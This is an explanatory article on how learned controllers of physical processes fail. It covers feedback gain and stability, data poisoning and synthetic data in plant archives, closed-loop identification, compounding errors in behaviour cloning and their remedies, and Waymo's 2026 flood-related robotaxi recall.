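# How learned controllers of physical processes fail: drift, poisoned training data and self-generated training data

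## Feedback, drift and training data: the background

A learned controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical process into actions on that process, with parameters fitted to data. The rule can be as small as one number that sets how far a valve opens for each degree of temperature error, or as large as a neural network that maps camera images to the movements of a robot arm. Roboticists call such a rule a policy. An early form is adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces it back to the 1950s and to autopilots for high-performance aircraft, which flew under too many different conditions for one fixed setting to work.

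A small error in such a rule, or in the data used to fit it, can grow. The controller's actions change the process, which changes the next measurements, and the controller uses those measurements to choose its next actions. Someone may later fit the next controller to records of these measurements and actions.

A model that only predicts can be wrong without affecting its own inputs, as when a weather forecast misses a storm. Other predictions change what they predict. A traffic forecast, for example, can send drivers onto the recommended road and jam it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call these predictions performative and observe that when nobody accounts for their influence, it looks like an unwelcome change in the data, which people routinely answer by retraining. A controller's purpose is to influence the process it acts on. Bitmead (2025) points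 out in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* that engineers therefore collect data in one operating environment and use them to build something that will create a different one. Machine-learning practitioners usually test a model on data held back from training, but for a controller that test measures performance in the environment that the new controller will replace.

### Plant, state, loop and stability

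Control engineers call the controlled process the plant, whether it is a water tank, an aircraft, a robot arm or a building. The plant's state at a given moment is the information that, together with all later inputs, is enough to calculate what the plant will do next. The state of a simple tank is its water level, and the state of a robot arm is the position and speed of every joint. Bitmead warns that the state is a property of the model more than of the plant, since no real plant matches its model exactly.

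In a closed loop, the controller's actions change the plant and therefore the controller's next measurements. If the connection is cut anywhere, the loop is open. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, on the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback, puts stability first among the issues in designing a controller, meaning that bounded disturbances should give bounded errors. In other words, a loop is stable if the effect of any one disturbance dies away instead of growing. Feedback can make an unstable plant stable, as when a rocket balances on its exhaust, but it can also make a stable plant unstable if used badly.

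### One plant, three gains

Let x be the temperature of a reactor, in degrees above its target, and suppose that the reaction feeds on its own heat, so that any deviation grows by a fifth at every step if nobody intervenes. A controller adds or removes heat, u, in proportion to the deviation:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −kx(t).

The number k is the gain, and in a learned controller it is what the data determine. Now let a constant error e enter at every step, perhaps from a steam valve that leaks a little. The two equations combine into

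x(t+1) = (1.2 − k)x(t) + e.

Whether the deviation settles depends on the loop factor a = 1.2 − k. Each step adds an error e, which is then multiplied by a at every later step. Starting from x = 0, the deviation after t steps is e(1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹), which equals e(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a). If a lies between −1 and 1, the deviation settles at e/(1 − a). Outside that range, it grows without limit.

| Gain k | Loop factor | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
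|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9e | 2.0e | 2.0e | settles at 2e |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 4.5e | 8.0e | 18.5e | settles at 20e |
| 0.15 | 1.05 | 5.5e | 12.6e | 209e | grows without limit |

The leak is the same in all three rows. With k = 0.7 the loop doubles it, with k = 0.25 the loop multiplies it by twenty, and with k = 0.15 the deviation passes 200e by the fiftieth step and reaches about 2,600e by the hundredth. The weakest controller, with k = 0.15, does cool the reactor when it is hot, but by less than the reaction heats it. Too much gain also fails. Above k = 2.2 the factor drops below −1, and the temperature swings wider and wider from one side of the target to the other.

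After five steps, the loop that will settle and the loop that will run away differ by only one e, which a noisy sensor could easily hide. A short trial of such a controller is therefore weak evidence of whether the factor is above or below 1.

Errors compound on three time scales. Within a run, each action changes the next measurement. In training, a bad record produces a bad rule, which the controller then applies at every step of every run. Across retraining rounds, the controller's actions shape the data used to train the next controller.

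### Within one run

The table describes this time scale but simplifies by keeping e constant. The error of a learned controller tends to grow as the plant moves away from conditions in the training data, which is how robots that copy a demonstrator fail. At one step a second, the runaway reactor turns the leak into a deviation two hundred times its size in less than a minute. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, warns that when an AI system acts directly on control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operational technology, or OT, is the hardware and software that monitor and run physical processes.

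### From data to controller

Suppose the engineer has to estimate the figure 1.2. She starts the reactor ten times at x = 1 with u = 0, and each time reads 1.2 one step later. The usual method, least squares, picks the coefficient that minimizes the sum of squared errors. Here that coefficient is the sum of the products x(t)·x(t+1) divided by the sum of the squares x(t)², or 12/10 = 1.2. Then she adds an eleventh record, from a day when the sensor stuck and read 3 twice in a row. The estimate becomes (12 + 9)/(10 + 9), about 1.105. If she wants a loop factor of 0.95, she now chooses k = 0.155. The true loop factor is then 1.2 − 0.155 = 1.045, so the loop is unstable.

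The eleventh record is an outlier, a record far from the rest that can dominate a fitted model. It is one of eleven records but carries almost half the weight, because least squares weighs each record by the square of its size. An outlier can still be a correct reading. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), a guide to process-plant data, describes an engineer who deletes every feed-rate reading below some threshold to remove the periods when a unit was shut down. The filter also deletes genuine upsets, which may be the most useful readings in the archive. The common rule of discarding anything more than three standard deviations from the mean is also unreliable for a plant that runs in several modes, because no single mean represents them all.

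If an intruder had deliberately written the stuck reading into the plant's archive, the arithmetic would be the same, but it would be called data poisoning, which means altering training data to change what a model learns. CISA also counts inadvertent alteration as poisoning, which in practice is hard to tell from bad record-keeping. Unlike a sticking sensor, an intruder can choose the most damaging value.

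Synthetic sensor data are readings or images produced by a model instead of an instrument. They are attractive where real records are scarce or dangerous to obtain, such as records of a reactor overheating. Suppose the engineer adds to her ten true records ninety simulated ones, also starting at x = 1, from a simulator whose coefficient is 1.1. Least squares gives 1.11, so she sets the gain to 0.16 to get a factor of 0.95, but the true factor is 1.04. No single record looks odd, and the hundred records agree closely, so the estimate looks more trustworthy than the one she had from ten. CISA lists dependence on synthetic data alongside poisoning among the hazards of OT datasets.

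Accurate records can also mislead if the plant has changed since they were made. If the coefficient moves from 1.2 to 1.3, the factor for a controller with k = 0.25 rises from 0.95 to 1.05, even though the controller is unchanged. A difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use is called distribution shift. It happens every year in refineries. Winter gasoline has a higher vapour pressure than summer gasoline, as Siang and colleagues mention, so a model fitted only to summer records would have no data on winter blends. Model drift is the gradual loss of accuracy as the plant, its sensors or its surroundings change. For example, deposits build up inside a heat exchanger, or a pressure tap slowly clogs and gives wrong readings. Siang and colleagues cite a 2010 survey of Japanese industry on soft sensors, which are models that estimate a quality such as purity from easier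 measurements. The most pressing complaint was the work of maintaining the models, ahead of their accuracy.

### Why a well-controlled plant yields uninformative data

A running plant under good control produces unusual records. This causes problems for the obvious way to handle drift, which is to keep refitting the model on fresh records from the plant.

If the reactor runs with k = 0.7, an engineer who knows neither a nor b in x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) cannot recover them from the archive. The true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1. But because u was −0.7x at every step, the archive shows only x(t+1) = (a − 0.7b)x(t), with x halving each time. The true values fit this, but so do a = 1.9 and b = 2, or a = 0.5 and b = 0. The last pair wrongly implies that the reactor settles by itself and that the controller, having no effect, could be switched off to save money. More data of this kind would not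 distinguish the three pairs. Random disturbances do not help either, because when they change x, the controller changes u in the same fixed proportion. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), which concerns models of electricity demand on a grid, gives the general result that identification is not feasible with constant feedback and no outside signal. A more complicated feedback rule, of sufficiently high order, can break the fixed proportion between u and x.

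The archive lacks persistent excitation, meaning enough variety in the inputs for the data to determine the model. The formal condition, as in *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021), applies to the vector Φ of signals that enter the fit. It requires that there be a window length T and a positive number α such that the integral of ΦΦᵀ over every window of length T is at least α times the identity matrix. This means that within every window the signals must move by some minimum amount in every direction. For the reactor, Φ is the pair (x, u), and 0.7x + u is zero at every moment, so there is one direction in which the signals never move, and the condition fails.

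Records from real plants can be misleading as well as uninformative. Siang and colleagues retell an example from the control engineer John MacGregor, in which a controller maintains the purity of a distillation column's top product by adjusting the reflux, the share of condensed liquid that flows back into the column. More reflux gives purer product. Yet in closed-loop records high reflux goes with low purity, because the controller and the operators raise the reflux whenever purity drops. An analyst who fits a line through those records gets the sign of the effect wrong, and a controller built on that line would cut the reflux when the column needed more.

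Collecting more data does not by itself produce a better model. Continuous plants run at steady state by design, and engineers have long described their archives as data-rich but information-poor. Long stretches in which nothing changes add nothing to a model of how the plant responds. They can even make the model worse, because the under-informative parts of a very large record can swamp the informative ones. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017) addresses this problem by combining selected pieces of several gas-turbine archives, none of them sufficient alone.

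The direct remedy is to disturb the plant deliberately by adding a random signal r to the controller's output, so that u = −kx + r. Then u no longer moves in lockstep with x, and the records determine both a and b. The probe also disturbs the temperature. With k = 0.7, a probe with a standard deviation of 1 makes the temperature vary with a standard deviation of about 1.15. With k = 0.25 the figure is about 3.2, so probing causes more disturbance in the loop that most needs a better model. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit Alexander Feldbaum with stating this conflict in 1960 under the name of dual control. An action on an uncertain plant has to both probe it and keep it steady, and too much of either spoils the other. Wireless networks are one of the few places where Bitmead finds adaptive systems in wide operation. Every data packet in them carries a stretch of signal with no information in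 it, which uses a serious amount of capacity, because the adaptation stops working without it.

Persistent excitation is especially important in recent work that computes a controller directly from recorded trajectories, without a model. Much of that work relies on Willems' fundamental lemma. According to the lemma, as stated in *Informativity Conditions for Multiple Signals* (2025), recorded trajectories can represent all of a controllable linear plant's trajectories of a given length if the input is exciting enough. Bitmead objects that the lemma deals with noise-free data from linear systems of known dimension, conditions that an industrial archive seldom meets.

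The condition is sufficient for many purposes but not always necessary. In *Data informativity*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019) prove that some control problems can be solved from data too poor to identify the plant, while others require data that identify it. The reactor archive illustrates both cases. Every pair (a, b) that fits the records satisfies a − 0.7b = 0.5, so the gain 0.7 stabilises the plant whichever pair is the real one. But the records can't establish whether any other gain would stabilise it, which is what someone who wants to replace the controller needs to know.

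### Across retraining rounds

Bitmead gives an example of this from a sugar mill. In the mid-1990s, engineers at the Victoria Mill in Queensland, Australia, wanted a faster controller for the rollers that crush the cane. The mill already had two simple controllers. One adjusted roller speed to hold the level of cane in the feed chute, and the other adjusted a flap at the chute's exit to hold the torque. Both reacted too slowly when a new variety of cane arrived. The engineers applied large random signals to the mill, 30 per cent of full scale on the speed and 20 per cent on the flap, then fitted a model to the resulting data and designed a new controller from it. The new controller's performance was disappointing. Because the old controllers were running during the experiment, the model was accurate only for slow changes, but the new controller had to handle fast ones.

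The engineers redesigned the controller from the same model and, after a trial, rejected that version too. But they ran a new experiment while it was running the mill, and because it reacted faster, the data captured faster changes. A model fitted to those data produced the controller that the mill finally accepted. At each improvement, the engineers discarded all the older data sets. They knew how the controller in place was affecting their data, whereas an automatic procedure that refits on whatever is in the archive does not take that effect into account.

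The same experiments showed that closing the flap had almost no effect on the torque, although everyone had believed it would lower it. The fitted models kept showing this, so the engineers took the mill out of feedback for about eight minutes and moved the flap. The torque hardly changed, while the chute filled. The old pair of controllers had worked acceptably for years, which seemed to confirm the mistaken belief, but they had been controlling the chute level indirectly. When the level rose, the rollers sped up, which lowered the torque. The torque controller then opened the flap, which drained the chute.

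For many rounds of retraining there is a theory, though it comes from predictions about people and not from machines. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video, and promotes the videos with high predictions, so that its predictions partly come true. The average outcome is αf\* + βf, where f\* is a stable signal that the model cannot influence (the quality of the video, say), f is the current prediction, and β measures how strongly the prediction feeds back into the data. Retraining by least squares then gives

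f(t+1) = αf\* + βf(t).

This equation has the same form as the reactor equation, with β as the loop factor and αf\* in place of the constant error. Retraining settles from any starting point only if β lies between −1 and 1, and the prediction then settles at αf\*/(1 − β). With β = 0.95, the final prediction is twenty times what the stable signal alone would justify, even if every round of retraining works correctly.

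Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions restores convergence when β is too large. With a penalty of strength δ, the factor becomes β/(1 + δ), so a feedback of 1.05 and a penalty of 0.2 give 0.875. The prediction then converges to the right direction, but not necessarily to the size that the unpenalised problem requires. The theorem assumes unlimited data in every round and does not include plant dynamics. In a real controller, each round can both change what the data contain and reduce their variety.

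All of this requires α to be greater than zero, meaning that some of the data comes from outside the model. If a model trains only on its own output, the recursion becomes f(t+1) = f(t) plus that round's fitting error. The factor is then exactly 1, so a constant error of e per round adds up to 50e after fifty rounds.

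## Robots that copy a demonstrator: how small errors grow

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get a robot policy from a person. Someone drives the vehicle or guides the arm while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. A regression then fits the policy, a function from the readings to the actions. Behaviour cloning belongs to imitation learning, the wider field of learning tasks from demonstrations by an expert, which can be a person or another program.

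An early example is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) describes a version that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a direction of travel. He trained it on simulated road images, and it followed real roads under certain field conditions. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a human driver's reactions in under five minutes, on single-lane and multi-lane roads.

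Recordings of good driving turned out to be incomplete training data. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of steering back from the edge. If the network drifts a little to the right, the camera shows a view slightly unlike the training images, the network steers slightly worse, and the van drifts further. The policy's own actions cause the distribution shift. Like the archive of a well-run plant, the demonstrations contain little information about unusual states because whoever was in control kept those states from occurring.

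### A bound that grows with the square of the task length

Suppose a task takes T steps, and let ε be the probability that the cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Testing on held-back demonstrations measures ε. If mistakes had no consequences, the policy would make about Tε of them per run. But after one mistake the robot may be in a state that no demonstration covers, and every later action may be wrong too. The first mistake can come at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and can spoil up to T steps. Ross and Bagnell turned this into a theorem, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

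cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

For a task of 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10. Doubling the task's length doubles Tε but quadruples T²ε.

Nobody can improve the T² bound in general. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. Given the correct previous item, it errs with probability ε. In use, it predicts from its own previous output, so a mistake carries over to later items. With the figures above, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 items, almost fifty times Tε.

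### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm fits a first policy to the recorded states and actions.
2. That policy performs the task. In the early rounds the expert may take over at random for a fraction of the steps, because the first policies blunder into states that later ones will never see.
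3. For every state that came up, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken there.
4. The algorithm adds these labelled states to all the data collected so far and fits the next policy to the whole set.
5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, the algorithm returns whichever policy did best in validation.

DAgger can keep all its old data because each record pairs a state with the expert's action in that state, which is equally correct whichever policy got the robot there. At the Victoria sugar mill, by contrast, the engineers' records went out of date with each new controller.

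The guarantee for the best policy in the sequence is

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + uTε′ + a constant,

provided that the number of rounds is roughly proportional to uT. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. Near a cliff edge, where even the expert may not recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is back to growing with the square. The other quantity, ε′, is the error of the best single policy on the states collected over all the rounds. It can be much larger than ε if the chosen type of policy is too simple to fit the expert's behaviour both on and off the usual path.

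The proof treats each round as a turn in a prediction game. Refitting the policy to all the data so far is a strategy whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, so at least one policy in the sequence must do about that well on the states its own actions lead to. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds proven sufficient rises to the order of u²T².

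Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track floating in space that a badly steered kart could fall off. A linear controller learned from a person's demonstrations to steer using the pixels of a shrunken image, updating the steering five times a second. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed a recovery. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 records per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes policies at random, it still fell about twice a lap after twenty rounds.

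In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the planner had never been in. The player trained with DAgger also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner labeled those positions and the player learned to get out of them.

Falling off a track in a game does no damage, but a physical robot trained with DAgger has to make its early mistakes on real equipment or in a simulator accurate enough to replace it. The expert also has to be available in every round. DAgger's guarantee depends on labels that nobody has tampered with, so it would not cover poisoned demonstrations. Most interest is therefore in what a robot can learn from demonstrations alone.

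### When actions are continuous

The T²ε bound counts mistakes, which makes sense for a player who presses one of four buttons, but a steering angle is a real number. If the expert steers at 3 degrees and the clone at 3.01, that counts as a mistake, and the clone will make one at practically every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with functions of slope at most 1 on an interval. From n exact samples, a learner can estimate any such function to within about 1/n, but the expected rate of exact mismatches is still 1, and with ε = 1 the bound is useless. The natural replacement is the average distance between the clone's action and the expert's, which more data can make arbitrarily small. How much that distance grows over a run depends on the plant.

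Simchowitz and colleagues study a plant that moves deterministically from state x to f(x, u) under action u, where the learner does not know f. The learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each and must produce a policy without further access to the expert or the plant. The researchers compare the policy's error on the expert's states, which can be measured on held-out demonstrations, with its error when it controls the plant.

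They then make favorable assumptions about the plant and the expert. The plant and the expert's policy are smooth. The plant is stable by itself, in the strong sense that if two runs start from different states and receive different inputs, the effect of each difference shrinks by at least a fixed factor ρ < 1 per step, up to a constant. The plant is also stable in this sense when the expert controls it. Even under these assumptions, a close copy of the expert may not be safe.

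### Two plants that look the same in the demonstrations

It need not be, and two plants, each with two state variables, p and q, show why. The table gives both plants with a rounded version of the setting that Simchowitz and colleagues used in their simulation. The controller can add to both variables.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Next p with no control | 1.125p + 0.19q | −0.97p + 0.19q |
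| Next q with no control | −0.19p + 0.75q | 0.75q |
| Expert adds to p | −1.125p − 0.19q | 0.97p − 0.19q |
| Expert adds to q | 0.19p | nothing |
| Next state with the expert | p = 0, q shrinks to 0.75q | p = 0, q shrinks to 0.75q |

Suppose that every demonstration starts with p = 0. Then p stays at zero, q shrinks by a quarter per step, and the expert's only visible action is to add −0.19q to p. The records from the two plants are identical, and they do not show what the expert would do if p were not zero. In that case, the expert on plant A would push p down, and the expert on plant B would push it up.

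A clone that copies the visible behaviour adds −0.19q − kp to p, where k is a gain that the data do not determine. This cancels the influence of q, so that p evolves by itself, as in the scalar reactor of the previous section:

- on plant A, p is multiplied by 1.125 − k at each step, and it dies away only if k lies between 0.125 and 2.125;
- on plant B, p is multiplied by −0.97 − k, and it dies away only if k lies between −1.97 and 0.03.

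The ranges do not overlap, so no single k stabilizes both plants. The best compromise, k = 0.08, multiplies the error by about 1.05 in magnitude at each step on both plants, so an error grows roughly a hundredfold in 100 steps.

Both plants are stable without control, so leaving them alone would be safe. On plant A, p would grow by an eighth at each step on its own, but it pushes q down, and q then pulls p back. The expert cancels this natural correction and replaces it with a better one. Only the cancelling appears in the records, so the clone copies that without the replacement. The learner could avoid this by not copying the expert's response to q, but it would then imitate the expert badly on the states in the demonstrations.

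p can grow only after something moves it away from zero. In the full construction, half of the runs start in a separate region of the state space where the correct first action is a complicated curved function of the state. The expert applies this function exactly, which brings p to zero. The clone has only an estimate of the function, so its first action leaves p equal to the estimation error. From the second step on, each step multiplies this small error.

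### The theorem and its conditions

Let ε(n) be the error to which a learner can fit the expert's actions from n demonstrations, measured on the expert's own states. Simchowitz and colleagues construct families of problems, built on the two plants, in which a learner can reach ε(n) but any algorithm that returns a "simple" policy has, on at least one problem in the family, an expected execution error of at least a constant times

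the smaller of 1.05ᴴ·ε(n) and 1/(ML²).

L limits how steep the policy may be, and M limits how sharply it may curve. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for a task of 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. Doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 therefore multiplies the error by about 130, until it reaches the cap, whereas under the older bound it multiplied the worst case by four. Extra data helps only slowly, because ε(n) shrinks as a power of n. If it shrinks like 1/n, every 100 steps added to the task require about 130 times as many demonstrations to keep the error the same.

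A policy is simple if it is smooth, uses only the current state, and has no randomness beyond noise that is the same in every state. The proof depends on all three conditions. A smooth function is nearly a straight line close to zero, so the calculation with a single gain k applies to any smooth neural network. Noise that does not depend on the state cancels when comparing two runs with the same noise, so it cannot hide the growth. The theorem holds however the algorithm uses the data, so it covers behaviour cloning, methods that infer the expert's goals, and reinforcement learning from recorded data, even when the learner is told the true costs, provided that it has no further contact with the plant.

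This argument holds only if the learner does not know which plant it is controlling, because a learner that knew the plant was A would discard every policy that did not stabilise A.

Simchowitz and colleagues also show how policies that are not simple can avoid exponential error growth. Take a plant with one state variable, x(t+1) = ±ρx(t) + u(t), where ρ is known and greater than 1 but the sign is not. A time-dependent policy that alternates between u = −ρx and u = ρx brings x to zero within two steps, since one of the two actions must be right. A policy with state-dependent randomness can choose between the same two actions with equal probability, which gives x an even chance of reaching zero at each step. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the last movement, a simple form of adaptive control. For a broad class of smooth random policies, a weaker theorem still holds. Either the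 error grows exponentially, or it falls more slowly with extra data than the error on the expert's states does.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the plant itself may be unstable, then for any algorithm and any type of policy, including those with memory and randomness, there are problems where the error reaches a constant times 2ᴴ·ε(n), up to a fixed ceiling. Twenty doublings turn an error of one millionth into an error of about one. The expert's loop is still stable in these problems, so the demonstrations show no sign of instability. The construction needs at least 43 state variables for a task of 100 steps, so it does not contradict the one-variable tricks above.

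Another of their theorems shows that plain cloning works, even on a plant that is unstable without control, if the expert's states are sufficiently "spread". This means that their probability density changes only gradually over some convex region, with little probability near its edge. The execution error is then at most proportional to H times the error on the expert's states, plus a term for the edge. If p were spread around zero, the records would include the expert's reactions to p, and the learner could work out the gain from them.

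### The simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the construction, using plant A inside a system with four state variables. They trained small neural networks on 8,192 demonstrations, then ran them from 80 starting points for up to 32 steps and measured how far the state strayed along p.

With plain cloning, the error compounded. During training, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the error in actual runs rose, so choosing the network with the best validation score would have made the controller worse. A diffusion policy did better. It produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages, so its randomness can depend on the state. Diffusion policies with action chunking, where the robot executes several predicted actions in a row without taking a new observation, did better still and showed no exponential growth in error.

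All the learned policies did worse than no control at all. With the input held at zero, or even set to random noise, the error was larger at first but did not accumulate, because the plant is stable by itself. On this plant, feedback from a well-trained network therefore added more error than it removed. However, this measure only records deviation along p, and zero control does not perform the expert's task.

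### What a worst case leaves open

The theorem shows that a clone can fail even when the plant is stable, the expert's loop is stable and the error on held-back data is small. It does not give the probability of failure on an ordinary task. The construction uses two plants chosen so that each expert's policy would destabilise the other plant. The expert removes p completely in one step, and every demonstration that starts near zero has p at exactly zero. When a person guides a robot arm, the demonstrations vary more, which spreads the data, though not necessarily in the directions that matter. The factor of 1.05 comes from the construction and is not a measurement of any robot.

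The simulation uses the same construction, so it confirms that standard training methods fail on problems of this kind, but it cannot show how common such problems are. Simchowitz and colleagues describe their evidence for diffusion policies and chunking as preliminary.

### Action chunking

A robot can do better with less frequent feedback, even though feedback corrects errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on stability. While a chunk of actions is running, the policy does not react to its own deviation and so can't amplify it, and a stable plant reduces the deviation by itself. When the policy next gets feedback, its imperfect reaction may enlarge the deviation. If the chunk is long enough, the deviation shrinks more than it grows.

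Suppose, as a simplification, that the plant shrinks deviations by 10 per cent a step and that each time the controller looks at the plant's state, it can triple them. If it looks at every step, the deviation could grow by a factor of 2.7 each time. If it instead acts in chunks of 11 steps between looks, the deviation shrinks to 0.31 of its size and then at worst triples to 0.94, so it dies away over successive chunks. If each look could multiply the deviation by nine, the chunks would have to be 21 steps long. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which a look can multiply the deviation.

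Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a plant that is stable without control, if the chunks are long enough, the squared error of a run is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's states, and the constant does not depend on the length of the task. The proof assumes that the learned policy stabilises some model of the plant, though not necessarily an accurate one. The earlier theorem does not apply to chunked policies because, in the middle of a chunk, the action depends on an older state rather than the current one.

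The benefit of chunking comes from executing several predicted actions before predicting again. A policy that predicts ten actions but executes only the first still reacts at every step. In a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues separately varied the number of actions a network predicted and the number it executed. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number predicted mattered much less. The simulated expert was deterministic and the networks saw the full state, so chunking was not merely compensating for inconsistent demonstrations or hidden information.

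Many robot arms meet the stability condition because of how engineers set them up. The policy outputs a desired position for the hand, and a fast conventional controller moves the joints to reach it. The policy therefore acts on a stable system, in which a slightly wrong command leads to only a slightly wrong position. Without such a controller, chunking can do harm. Zhang and colleagues found that it ruined performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure that is unstable without feedback. Long chunks are also a practical problem on a real robot, which cannot respond to a person who steps into its path until the chunk ends.

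### Noise during the demonstrations

For unstable plants, the theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues rules out every remedy that leaves the demonstrations unchanged. Zhang and colleagues study a simple way to change them. While the expert controls the plant, a computer adds random noise to the expert's actions before they reach the plant, but records the actions the expert intended. On plants A and B, the noise would knock p away from zero, the expert would push it back, and the records would show the direction of the push.

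They prove that if half of the demonstrations have noise and half do not, the squared error of a run is at most proportional to the length of the task times the squared error on the demonstrations, divided by the square of the noise level. This holds for smooth plants and policies when the expert's loop is stable, whether or not the plant is stable by itself, and for noise up to a limit set by how sharply the plant and the policy curve. Several details turn out to matter:

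- The records must contain the intended action. In a HalfCheetah test with noise of about 0.4 on commands that range from −1 to 1, training on the noisy actions was catastrophic, while training on the intended ones improved performance.
- Some demonstrations should be free of noise. On a curved plant, noise shifts the average path, so a learner with only noisy runs never sees the expert's normal path exactly. With enough noisy demonstrations, the exact proportion made little difference.
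- The noise does not have to move the state in every direction, as persistent excitation would require. A policy's errors enter the plant through the same inputs as the noise, so a direction in which the noise barely moves the state is also one in which errors barely grow.

This method collects its data in a single round, and the learner never has to run the plant badly to be corrected. In simulated tests, Zhang and colleagues found that it performed about as well as DAgger and DART, an earlier method that adjusts the noise to the learner's errors. On a simulated humanoid, plain noise was more reliable than either. They conclude that, in theory, the learner does not need to consult the expert repeatedly, but they leave open how much doing so helps in practice.

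These comparisons are all simulated. Using a physical robot adds a difficulty, because someone has to disturb its motion while it works. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform random noise may not suit highly dexterous tasks. Their proof also relies on smoothness, which some controllers lack. They give the example of model-predictive control, which recomputes an optimal plan at every step.

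## Robotaxis on flooded roads, 2026

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty robotaxi drove into floodwater, which carried it into Salado Creek. Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that nobody was injured. The car belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and had started service in San Antonio only in late February. It then recalled the software on all 3,791 vehicles in its driverless fleet.

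The robotaxi failed on a public road, and almost everything known about its controller comes from Waymo. The cloned policies in the previous section failed mostly in simulations, where researchers could inspect every part of the controller. According to Waymo, the robotaxi detected the water, so distribution shift may not fully explain the failure, even though the training data presumably contained few floods. One wrong decision at the water's edge was enough to cause the failure, without a long chain of compounding errors.

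### What Waymo told the regulator

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for the recall, Waymo wrote that the car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. Waymo described the defect as follows: on "higher speed roadways", a car might slow down but not stop when it detects a lane that is or may be too flooded to cross. It estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had this defect.

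Waymo left the field for the cause blank. It did not give the depth of the water, the distance at which the car detected it or the car's speed when it drove in. It named the entire driving system as the faulty component, without specifying which parts had learned their behaviour from data. Software that recognises water in camera images is normally learned, but the decision to slow down instead of stopping could have come from a trained network, a rule that an engineer wrote, or both, so it is uncertain whether a learned component caused the accident.

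Waymo did not explain why the speed of the road mattered either. One possible reason is stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed. With moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 53 metres from 40 mph. On the faster road it therefore has to judge the water from further away, where the surface is harder to see. This reason weakens as the car slows, because a slow car can stop almost at once. Or engineers may have made the system reluctant to stop on fast roads, where a stationary car may be hit from behind.

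### Detecting water and deciding to stop

A simplified calculation separates the two ways the system could have failed. Let p be the car's estimate of the probability that the water is too deep to cross. Let C be the loss from driving into deep water and S the loss from stopping, whether or not the water is deep. The car should stop if pC is greater than S, that is, if p is greater than S/C.

Suppose the right value of S/C is 0.1, but the system uses 0.4 on fast roads because it overestimates the danger of stopping there. A car that estimates p at 0.3 will then slow down and drive in. It has detected the water and estimated p reasonably, but it responds wrongly because its value of S/C is too high. If the water was obviously deep and p should have been 0.95, the estimate was wrong too, even though the car detected something. Waymo's phrase "potentially untraversable" fits both cases.

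Distribution shift could have caused either fault. With few floods in its training data, a network might estimate depth badly. If the response was also learned, it might have been unreliable on flooded fast roads because the training data lacked examples of them. But if an engineer set the threshold by hand, the problem was a design that nobody had tested well enough in floods, and more training data would not necessarily have fixed it. The circumstances fit distribution shift, since floods are rare and the city was new to the service, but nobody outside Waymo can confirm that it was the cause.

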